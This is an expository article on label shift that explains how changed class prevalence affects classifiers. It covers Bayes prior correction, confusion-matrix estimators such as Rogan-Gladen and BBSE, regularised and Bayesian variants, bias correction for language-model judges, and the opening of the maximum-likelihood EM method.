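# Label shift: estimating changed class proportions and correcting classifiers when a model moves between sites

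## What label shift is and what it does to a classifier

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later used on, while what each class looks like stays the same. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a class, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", usually with a probability. In the standard example, one hospital trains a classifier on its own patients, 10% of whom have a certain disease. A second hospital, where 1% of patients have the disease, then uses the same classifier. Sick patients' scans look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients' scans. But at the second hospital the classifier overestimates the probability of disease, and most of its alarms are false.

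Such differences can come from local health measures or the season. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of two regions that take different measures against an infection, so that the disease is rarer in one but has the same symptoms in both. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagined a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it marks 5% of a week's patients as positive. The classifier is the same, so the patients must have changed. They suggested that the true rate is probably above 5%, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

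Label shift has no single agreed name. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, prefer "prior probability shift" and list seven alternatives, including "target shift" and "label shift". In medical papers it is often called "prevalence shift".

### The definition, and the shifts it leaves out

Write x for the input and y for the class. The *source* is the site or dataset that supplied the training data, and the *target* is the site where people use the classifier; p_s and p_t stand for probabilities at each. The *class prior* p(y) is the share of each class in a population, which for a disease is its prevalence. The distribution p(x|y) describes the inputs within one class: what the X-rays of pneumonia patients look like, across the whole range from faint cases to obvious ones. Multiplying the two gives the full distribution of labelled inputs, p(x,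 y) = p(y) p(x|y). Label shift changes the first factor and leaves the second alone:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(y) p_s(x|y)

This is a strong assumption because all of p(x|y) has to be the same at both sites, including the ratio of early to late cases and any marks the scanner leaves on the image.

Under *covariate shift* the inputs change but p(y|x) does not. For example, a program that learned to outline tumours from radiologists' outlines might move to a hospital with older patients. The scans differ, but a radiologist would still draw the same outline on any given scan, so the old p(y|x) remains correct. Under label shift, p(y|x) does change. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in ordinary times and much stronger evidence in an epidemic, though the coughs are the same.

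*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and class, usually because the class has come to mean something else. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on a chest X-ray, which a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Textbooks often define concept shift by the change in p(y|x), which is a little misleading because p(y|x) also changes under label shift. González and colleagues distinguish the two by p(x|y), which stays fixed under label shift and changes under concept shift. Under label shift, the change in p(y|x) comes entirely from the prior, so Bayes' rule can undo it. For concept shift, González and colleagues knew of no method built to estimate the new class shares.

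In *conditional shift*, the class keeps its meaning but p(x|y) changes. For example, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that tumours may look different on another scanner or in another demographic group.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that label shift and covariate shift can both hold at once if the input determines the class with certainty. If each X-ray could come only from sick patients or only from healthy ones, adding more sick patients would not change anyone's diagnosis. Label shift therefore harms a classifier on ambiguous inputs, which could belong to more than one class.

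### Why diseases fit the assumption

The usual argument for holding p(x|y) fixed is causal. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Diagnosis is anticausal too, because the disease produces the symptoms. They assume that the mechanism turning cause into effect is independent of how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Under this assumption, pneumonia can become fifty times more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray, which is label shift. When the input causes the label, the same reasoning suggests that p(y|x) stays fixed while p(x) changes, so covariate shift is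 the natural expectation.

Schölkopf and colleagues present this as an assumption about how nature usually behaves, and they give no theorems for it. It fails whenever an outside factor changes both the frequency of a disease and its appearance.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) proposes testing whether the image causes the label by asking if someone could have changed the label by editing the image beforehand. If the label for a photograph of a skin lesion comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change it, so the disease causes the image and label shift is plausible. If the label is a dermatologist's judgement of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from looking at the lesion, editing the photograph could well change it, so the image causes the label, even though the pictures in the two datasets may be identical. Some labels are hard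 to classify this way. A radiology report looks like a reading of the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

Developers also cause label shift when they choose training data, even if the patient population doesn't change. Many train on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases because learning from a rare class is hard. Castro and colleagues note that when selection depends only on the class, p(x|y) stays the same and only the prior changes.

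### What a change of prior does to a positive result

Suppose a test has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% *specificity*, meaning that it clears 90% of people who do not. If 1,000 patients take it at the first hospital, where prevalence is 10%, it flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. So 90 of the 180 patients who test positive, or 50%, have the disease.

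At the second hospital, prevalence is 1%. Of 1,000 patients, 10 are sick, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so now only 9 of the 108 positives are real, about 8%. This share is low because there are far more healthy patients to flag by mistake, even though the test is no worse at telling sick from healthy.

Real classifiers show the same drop. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the RARE25 challenge, in which eleven teams submitted programs to spot early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises cancer risk. The organisers set each program's cut-off so that it caught 90% of the cancerous images, then measured its *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that were real. The winning entry scored 0.320 on the full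 test set, which had 3,232 cancerous images among 26,408. When the organisers resampled the set to one cancerous image per hundred normal ones, closer to routine surveillance, its median score was 0.035.

Almost all of that drop follows from the change in the mix of classes. A positive predictive value of 0.320 at 90% sensitivity implies false alarms on about 27% of normal images. If those two rates stay the same but only one image in a hundred is abnormal, the positive predictive value falls to about 0.033.

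### Correcting the probabilities when the new prior is known

If someone knows the prevalence at the target, from medical records or an epidemiological survey, the repair takes a few lines of algebra. Bayes' rule at the target, with p_s(x|y) put in place of p_t(x|y), gives

p_t(y|x) = p_s(x|y) p_t(y) / p_t(x)

Bayes' rule at the source, rearranged, gives

p_s(x|y) = p_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y)

Substituting this into the line above produces

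p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) × [p_t(y) / p_s(y)] × [p_s(x) / p_t(x)]

The last bracket is the same for every class, so it can go, provided the results are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is

p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) w(y), where w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y)

The ratio w(y), called the *importance weight*, measures how much more or less common class y is at the target site than at the source. There is no need to model what X-rays look like, because p(x|y) cancels.

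In the example, a positive result at the first hospital meant a 50% chance of disease. The weight is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for disease and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for health. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.55, and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.55) is 8.3%, which matches the head count of 9 in 108.

With two classes, the correction is easier to see in odds. Moving from 10% to 1% prevalence divides every patient's odds of disease by 11. A patient the classifier put at 90% (odds of 9 to 1) drops to 45%, and one at 99% drops to 90%. Because the divisor is the same for everyone, the patients' ranking by probability of disease does not change.

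Besides the prior, the formula requires accurate source probabilities. A classifier is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among patients given a 30% risk, 30% have the disease. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives a 90% risk to source patients of whom only half are sick. The correction turns 90% into 45%, but the true figure at the second hospital is 8.3%. Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated right after training, which is why *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) treats correcting for the prior alone as insufficient.

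Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested corrections for label shift on 30 medical image tasks. They measured performance on balanced data and then on data with class imbalances of up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, the most popular fix, was not enough because it divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number, whereas the correction for label shift adds log w(y) to the raw score of each class. A version with an added constant for each class, fitted on calibration data weighted by w(y), kept the error close to zero at all imbalances and still worked when they slightly changed the assumed prevalences.

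All this assumes that p_t(y) is known. If it isn't, it has to be estimated from the target's unlabelled inputs. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) identifies two dominant methods. One uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of its outputs against the true classes. The other uses expectation-maximisation, an iterative way of finding the most likely prior.

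### Which measures of performance change

A figure in the same study by Godau and colleagues shows what happens when a classifier with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 moves from development data, where 50 of 100 images are malignant, to a deployment site, where 10 of 100 are. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarizes true and false positives and negatives, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The other measures can also be calculated from these counts and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

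| Measure | 50% malignant | 10% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the two above) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Sensitivity is calculated only from sick patients and specificity only from healthy ones, so if p(x|y) is the same at both sites, a fixed rule applied to x has the same sensitivity and specificity at both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) also stays the same, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which doesn't depend on how common each class is.

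Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the prior, so it drifts towards the rate for the more common class. In the table it rises while the alarms become much less trustworthy. In the 90/90 example it stays at 90% because the two rates are equal, but at 1% prevalence a program that called everyone healthy would score 99%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. Weighting the error rates for each class from source data by the target's prior gives an estimate of accuracy at the new site without any labels from it.

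Label shift also affects calibration. A classifier cannot in general be calibrated at two sites with different priors, because the same score corresponds to a probability of 50% at one site and 8% at the other.

Choosing the best cut-off requires calibrated probabilities and a judgment of how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the classifier should flag anyone whose true probability exceeds 50%, which at the second hospital corresponds to an uncorrected score above 92%. If a missed case is nine times worse, the cut-off should be a true probability of 10%, or an uncorrected score of 55%. Godau and colleagues found that cut-offs tuned on development data did not carry over to data with other prevalences, whereas recalibrating the scores first reduced the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average. Label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged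 for a given cut-off, but changing the cut-off trades one against the other.

AUC ignores the prior, but reporting it can still mislead. Flores and colleagues point out that it measures how a perfectly calibrated version of the scores would perform, however well or badly the actual scores are calibrated. The RARE25 winner had an AUC of 0.920 on the full test set, but at realistic prevalence about 96% of its alarms were false.

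Under the label shift assumption, sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but in clinical data they vary somewhat with prevalence. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) pooled 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, had earlier found a significant association between prevalence and one or the other in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. They think the likely cause is patient spectrum: places with more disease also see a different range of patients, so p(x|y) changes along with p(y). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports a modest effect of 0.1 to 0.5 points of specificity for each point of prevalence. If that held in the worked example, specificity at the second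 hospital would be between 91% and 94.5%, and a positive result would mean disease in 9% to 14% of cases instead of 8%. Most of the difference between the hospitals would still come from prevalence, but the error from assuming constant specificity would not be negligible.

A change in p(x|y) can also come from a third variable. A *spurious attribute*, written z, is a feature such as the patient's sex or the type of scanner that goes with the class in the source but need not do so at the target. A *group* is one combination of class and attribute, (y, z): sick patients scanned on the portable machine, say. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses age as the extra variable, with symptoms that look the same everywhere once disease and age are both given. Within a class the inputs are then a mixture over ages,

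p(x|y) = Σ_z p(x|y, z) p(z|y)

and the mixture changes whenever p(z|y) does, even if no group looks any different. Imagine a classifier that catches 95% of cases in old patients and 60% in young ones. Where four in five of the sick are old, its sensitivity is 88%. Where four in five are young, it is 67%, and a correction that adjusts only for the prevalence of the disease will give wrong probabilities there.

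## Theory: estimating class priors from a confusion matrix

The share of patients a classifier flags is usually a wrong estimate of how common a disease is at a new hospital. In the worked example, the test at the second hospital flags 108 of 1,000 patients, which would put prevalence at 10.8% when it is really 1%. Epidemiologists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment now named after them.

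### The two-class correction

Write h for the hit rate (the sensitivity), f for the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) and π for the unknown prevalence at the target. Some of the flagged patients are sick people the test caught, and the rest are healthy people it flagged by mistake, so the flagged share a is

a = hπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (a − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the hit rate is 90%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the classifier flags 30% of the target's patients. Then prevalence is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 25%. As a check, if 25% of patients are sick, true positives make up 22.5% of all patients and false alarms 7.5%, which adds up to the 30% flagged.

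The raw count is too high when the disease is rare and too low when it is common. With these error rates, missed cases and false alarms cancel only at a prevalence of 50%. The formula also supports Lipton and colleagues' guess about their pneumonia classifier. The classifier flagged 0.1% of patients in August, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1%, and false alarms cannot account for the 5% it flagged in January. If it catches 80% of cases, the true rate in January is about 6.2%.

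Only *a* comes from target data, and measuring it takes no labels. The other two numbers come from labelled source data, and the method works because label shift leaves them unchanged.

The estimate is sensitive to error when its denominator, h − f, is small. For a poor classifier with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, h − f is 0.10, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the flagged share by ten.

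| | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 50% |
| Share flagged when prevalence is 25% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Standard error of that share, 1,000 patients | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error of the estimated prevalence | 1.8 points | 15.8 points |

More target patients would shrink that last figure but would not correct errors in h and f. If someone measured the poor classifier's false-alarm rate as 52% when it was really 50%, the estimate would be about 6% instead of 25%, however many patients the hospital scanned. If h equals f, the classifier flags the same share of patients at every prevalence, so the count can't be used to estimate prevalence.

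### Where the correction came from

Lipton and colleagues trace the estimator to 1966, having learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had developed it first. In *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, Buck and Gart (1966) studied how measures of agreement between two tests depend on prevalence. The second part of the study, by Gart and Buck (1966), supplied a probabilistic model for comparing tests. Rogan and Gladen's paper followed in 1978. In machine learning, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker used the confusion matrix for the same purpose in 2002, and Forman returned to the method in a 2008 paper. Its two-class form is now called "adjusted count". The method is a form of quantification, which means estimating how common each class is without needing to classify every case correctly.

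Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to HIV survey data in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% (208 of 221 infected people) and a specificity of 96.9% (31 of 32 uninfected people). The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

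So the correction halves the estimate and leaves it too uncertain to rule out a value near zero. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula has one term each for the survey, the sensitivity and the specificity. Here about four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people. One of them tested positive, and if that person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone tested is healthy, so small errors in the specificity affect the estimate far more than errors in the sensitivity.

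### Many classes

Lipton and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes and any classifier, under the name Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). Write ŷ for the classifier's output. The classifier computes ŷ from the input x alone, so the distribution of its outputs within a class depends only on the classifier and on p(x|y). Neither changes under label shift, and therefore

p_t(ŷ|y) = p_s(ŷ|y)

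The share of target inputs that receive output i is then a sum over the true classes:

p_t(ŷ=i) = Σ_j p_s(ŷ=i|y=j) p_t(y=j)

It is convenient to put this in terms of the importance weights w(j) = p_t(j)/p_s(j). Let C be the confusion matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source inputs that belong to class j and receive output i. Let b be the list of predicted shares at the target. Then

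b = Cw, so w = C⁻¹b

Multiplying each weight by the source prior of its class gives the target prior. With the good classifier above and a source in which half the patients are sick, C has 0.45 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it, and b is (0.30, 0.70). The solution is w = (0.5, 1.5), so the target prevalence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, as before.

In practice, a developer splits the labelled source data in two, trains the classifier on one half and measures C on the other, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on the examples it learned from. If the classifier was trained on other data, all of the labelled data can be used to measure C. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, because C records its mistakes. This is an advantage over the Bayes correction in the previous section, which needs accurate probabilities. The estimator also does not have to model x, which may have millions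 of dimensions for an image.

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Label shift holds.
2. Every class that occurs at the target also occurs in the source.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible.

The first assumption is stronger than the estimator needs. The appearance of a class may change as long as the classifier's error rates within the class do not. But if the error rates change, more data will not correct the estimate. The sensitivity of the classifier described earlier fell from 88% to 67% because the sick patients at the target site were younger. If its false-alarm rate is 10% at both sites and the true prevalence at the target is 25%, it flags 24.25% of patients there, and the formula, still using 88%, gives a prevalence of 18%.

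The second assumption can easily fail unnoticed. If a new disease appears at the target site, C has no column for it, and the estimator counts its patients under the known diseases most similar to the new one.

The third means that two different mixes of classes must never produce the same predicted shares. Lipton and colleagues suggest that this holds whenever the classifier gives each label more often to members of that class than to members of any other class. This is right for two classes but can fail with four. Suppose a classifier labels members of A and B correctly 40% of the time, as each other 10%, and as C and D 25% each. It also labels members of C and D correctly 40% of the time, as each other 10%, and as A and B 25% each. Every class meets their condition, yet an equal mix of A and B produces 25% of each label, and so does an equal mix of C and D, so the confusion matrix is singular.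 It is safer to calculate how close the matrix is to singular, which requires only source data.

### The error bound, term by term

The standard measure of how close C is to being singular is its smallest singular value, σ. This is the smallest factor by which C can scale a change in the weights. If σ is 0.05, some change in the class mix barely changes the predicted shares, and an error of one percentage point in those shares can become an error of 0.2 in the weights.

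Let n be the number of labelled source inputs used to measure C, m the number of unlabelled target inputs and k the number of classes. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with probability very close to one,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

where ŵ is the estimate, c is a constant and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. (Their theorem calls σ the smallest eigenvalue, but their appendix uses the singular value.)

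**The factor 1/σ²** depends on the classifier. For a balanced two-class source, σ is 0.4 for the good classifier and about 0.05 for the poor one, so the bound on the squared error is about 65 times larger for the poor one. Rare source classes also increase the factor, because even a perfect classifier has σ equal to the share of the rarest class. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the candidate classifier with the largest σ.

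The term ‖w‖² log n / n accounts for errors in the estimated confusion matrix, and it grows with the size of the shift. If pneumonia goes from 0.1% of the source to 5% of the target, its weight is 50 and ‖w‖² is about 2,500. If the developer had trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the weights would be 0.1 for sick patients and 1.9 for healthy ones, and ‖w‖² would be 3.6. This is why Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting a balanced training set when the target's prior is unknown.

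The term k log m / m accounts for sampling error in the predicted shares at the target. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to collect, so this term can often be made small. The remaining error then depends on how many labelled source inputs were used to estimate C, and more target inputs won't reduce it.

A second bound covers the target prior itself, which is often what people want. It scales the squared error in the weights by the square of the largest source class share. For a balanced source with k classes, this factor is 1/k², which cancels the large 1/σ² that comes with having many classes. Estimating class shares is therefore easier than the bound on the weights suggests.

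The theorem applies only when n exceeds 80 log n / σ², which requires about 4,200 labelled source inputs for one of the classifiers here and about 420,000 for the other. The correction can be useful with far fewer, so the theorem is unsuitable for choosing a sample size. The bound is more useful for understanding what makes the problem harder than for predicting how large the error will be.

The same equation also gives a test for whether the prior has changed, because under the three assumptions the predicted shares differ between source and target exactly when the priors do.

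### Near-singular matrices and impossible answers

A confusion matrix often becomes singular because of a rare class. If 0.1% of the source has some disease and its signs are ambiguous, the classifier may never rank it first, so its row in C is all zeros. Lipton and colleagues offer three remedies. The first is to use soft outputs, averaging the probabilities the classifier assigns to each class instead of counting how often that class comes first. The equation b = Cw still holds with these averages. A class that never comes first may still get a 5% probability on its own members and 1% on everyone else, which is enough to make its row useful. The second is to merge classes that the classifier cannot separate. Their individual shares can then no longer be estimated, but the estimates for the other classes stay accurate. The third is to use a pseudo-inverse, which picks one of the many solutions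 that fit.

Even an invertible matrix can give impossible answers. If the good classifier, with its 10% false-alarm rate, flags only 8% of patients, the estimated prevalence is −2.5%. This can happen by chance when disease is very rare at the target, or because the false-alarm rate has changed. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as evidence about the formula's inputs, since no true prevalence could produce those figures together.

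A negative weight is especially harmful if the classifier is retrained with weighted examples, because training would then reward mistakes on that class. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining. If σ falls below a chosen threshold, they make no correction and leave all weights at one.

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replaced that switch with a gentler method, which they call RLLS. They estimate the shift θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class when nothing has changed, by minimising

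‖Ĉθ − (b̂ − Ĉ1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖

Hats mark quantities estimated from samples, 1 is a vector of ones, and Δ reflects how uncertain Ĉ is. The first term favours weights that fit the predicted shares, and the second penalises large shifts. The penalty uses the length of θ because squaring it would shrink large shifts too much. The final weights are 1 + λθ̂, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is one half, an estimated weight of 3 becomes 2.

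Their error bound needs no minimum sample size, and its target-sample term no longer grows with the number of classes. The drawback is a bias towards "no shift". They also give a rule for when to correct, based on σ and the largest shift a user wants to guard against. Under this rule, ignoring logarithms and assuming ample source data, a user guarding against a move from 50% to 25% prevalence would apply the weights once there are about 13 target patients for the good classifier, or about 800 for the poor one.

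RLLS returns a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, treats both the confusion matrix and the target prior as unknown and calculates a probability distribution over them, which gives credible intervals. The method also builds a graph that links classes with similar names or images, and its prior distribution favours solutions in which linked classes have similar frequencies. It smooths each column of the confusion matrix in the same way, so the estimates for a class with few labelled examples also use data from the other classes.

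Kimura proves that the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size, and that a denser graph gives a tighter bound on the variance. In a simulation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Kimura's method had a summed error in the class shares of 0.22 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.62 for BBSE and 0.92 for RLLS.

Smoothing relies on a weak assumption, that similar classes are about equally common. Two lung diseases can look alike on an X-ray while one is a hundred times rarer, and smoothing would then raise the rare one's estimated share. Kimura shows that the bias from a wrong graph fades as data accumulate, but people would most want smoothing when samples are small.

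### Rates measured by language-model judges

Since 2025 the two-class formula has also been used to estimate how often a language model answers correctly when another model, the *judge*, grades its answers. Developers often use a judge because human graders are slow and expensive. The two classes are "correct" and "incorrect", and the share of answers the judge accepts is the proportion of predicted positives, with the same bias as before. A set of answers that humans have also graded serves as the labelled source.

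In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Such a judge overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. They also applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

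However, the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels bring the width below 0.1, but the example is favourable because the judge accepts 30% of answers, exactly its false-acceptance rate. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval cannot extend below that. By their formula, 200 labels would give a width of about 0.21 if the same judge accepted half of the answers.

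The human labels could instead be used to grade the model's answers directly. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the best case. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met this threshold, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

High overall accuracy is not enough, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate, but its h − f is zero.

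Several 2026 papers show what happens when one of the error rates is poorly known:

- Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a judge to measure how often language models recommend products or films that are not in the catalogue. For films, the human-labelled sample held only three titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.
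- *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that noticed only about a fifth of the defects in an automated agent's work. If it reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact hit rate and on a specificity that nobody had measured.
- *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers content that makes up 0.1% of a platform. A false-alarm rate of just 0.1% then makes about half of all detections false, so the measured rate is nearly double the true one.
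- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a classifier compare 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers and correct the share it found similar. The hit rate came from 70 labelled pairs and the specificity from 94. Whenever the raw share fell below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%, the corrected figure became zero.

Other papers account for the uncertainty. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples both the human-labelled data and the test data, so its intervals reflect uncertainty from both. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) keeps the judge's count uncorrected and adjusts the pass threshold. If the judge has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, testing whether a model fails less than 5% of the time becomes testing whether the judge flags less than 14% of outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained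 maximum likelihood.

*Prediction-powered inference* is a serious rival to this approach. It measures the judge's average error on the human-labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's score on the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect. On Chatbot Arena data with a tenth of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for a tuned version of the method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be much use. In simulations with a judge right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times wider.

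But Chen and colleagues drew the labelled answers at random from the same pool as the rest, so there was no label shift. Under label shift, prediction-powered inference is biased, because the judge's average error depends on how many answers are correct. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and half of the human-labelled answers are correct. It accepts 60% of those, overestimating their accuracy by 10 points. On a new set where 90% are correct, it accepts 84%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10 points and gives 74%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 90%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as the two sets' accuracies moved apart. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when a random sample of the target can be labelled, and Rogan–Gladen is for when the labels come from somewhere else.

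Even then, the judge has to make mistakes at the same rates in both places, which is Lipton and colleagues' first assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using one set of human labels to correct the scores of two models. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The corrected estimates put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by only 12.7 and 11.5 points.

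The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, h − f was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, so the error rates measured on one model did not apply to the other, and dividing by a small h − f magnified the resulting error. With separate labels for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were wide, from about −0.64 to +0.53 for one judge and from −0.64 to +0.35 for the other.

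## Theory: estimating class priors by maximum likelihood

In its usual form, the confusion-matrix estimator counts a patient with a 51% probability of disease the same as one with a 99% probability. The maximum-likelihood estimator uses the probabilities themselves and picks the class prior that makes the unlabelled inputs from the target site most probable.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) introduced the method in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, with case-control studies in mind. Researchers in such studies may recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so the training data don't show how common the disease is. The method is now often called Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS).

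### The likelihood of unlabelled inputs

Write π(y) for a candidate target prior. Under label shift, the target's inputs are a mixture of the classes in proportions π, so the probability of seeing input x is

p_t(x) = Σ_y p_s(x|y) π(y)

Nobody can write down p_s(x|y) for a chest X-ray, but Bayes' rule lets us replace it with p_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y). This gives

p_t(x) = p_s(x) × Σ_y p_s(y|x) π(y) / p_s(y)

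The factor p_s(x) does not depend on π, so it has no effect on which prior is best. Taking logarithms and adding up over the m target inputs leaves

ℓ(π) = Σ_i log Σ_y p_s(y|x_i) π(y) / p_s(y)

The inner sum is the ratio of an input's probability at the target to its probability at the source, if π is the true target prior. In the earlier example of the 90/90 test, the source prevalence is 10% and half of flagged patients are sick. If prevalence at the target were 25%, the sum for a flagged patient would be 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 1.67, so the flagged share would rise from 18% to 30%.

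The inner sum is linear in π, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. So ℓ is concave, and any local maximum is also a global maximum. Saerens and colleagues warned that their algorithm might get stuck at a lower local maximum, but Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that none exist. They also proved that ℓ is bounded above as long as every class occurs in the source. More than one π can still maximize ℓ if two different mixes of classes produce the same distribution of inputs.

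### The EM steps

If the target patients had labels, we could estimate the prior by counting. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around the missing labels by alternating between guessing them and counting the guesses. It starts from the source prior, π⁽⁰⁾(y) = p_s(y), and repeats two steps:

1. **E-step.** Correct every patient's probabilities as if the current estimate were the true prior: p⁽ᵗ⁾(y|x_i) ∝ p_s(y|x_i) π⁽ᵗ⁾(y) / p_s(y), rescaled to sum to one.
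2. **M-step.** Average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate: π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾(y) = (1/m) Σ_i p⁽ᵗ⁾(y|x_i).

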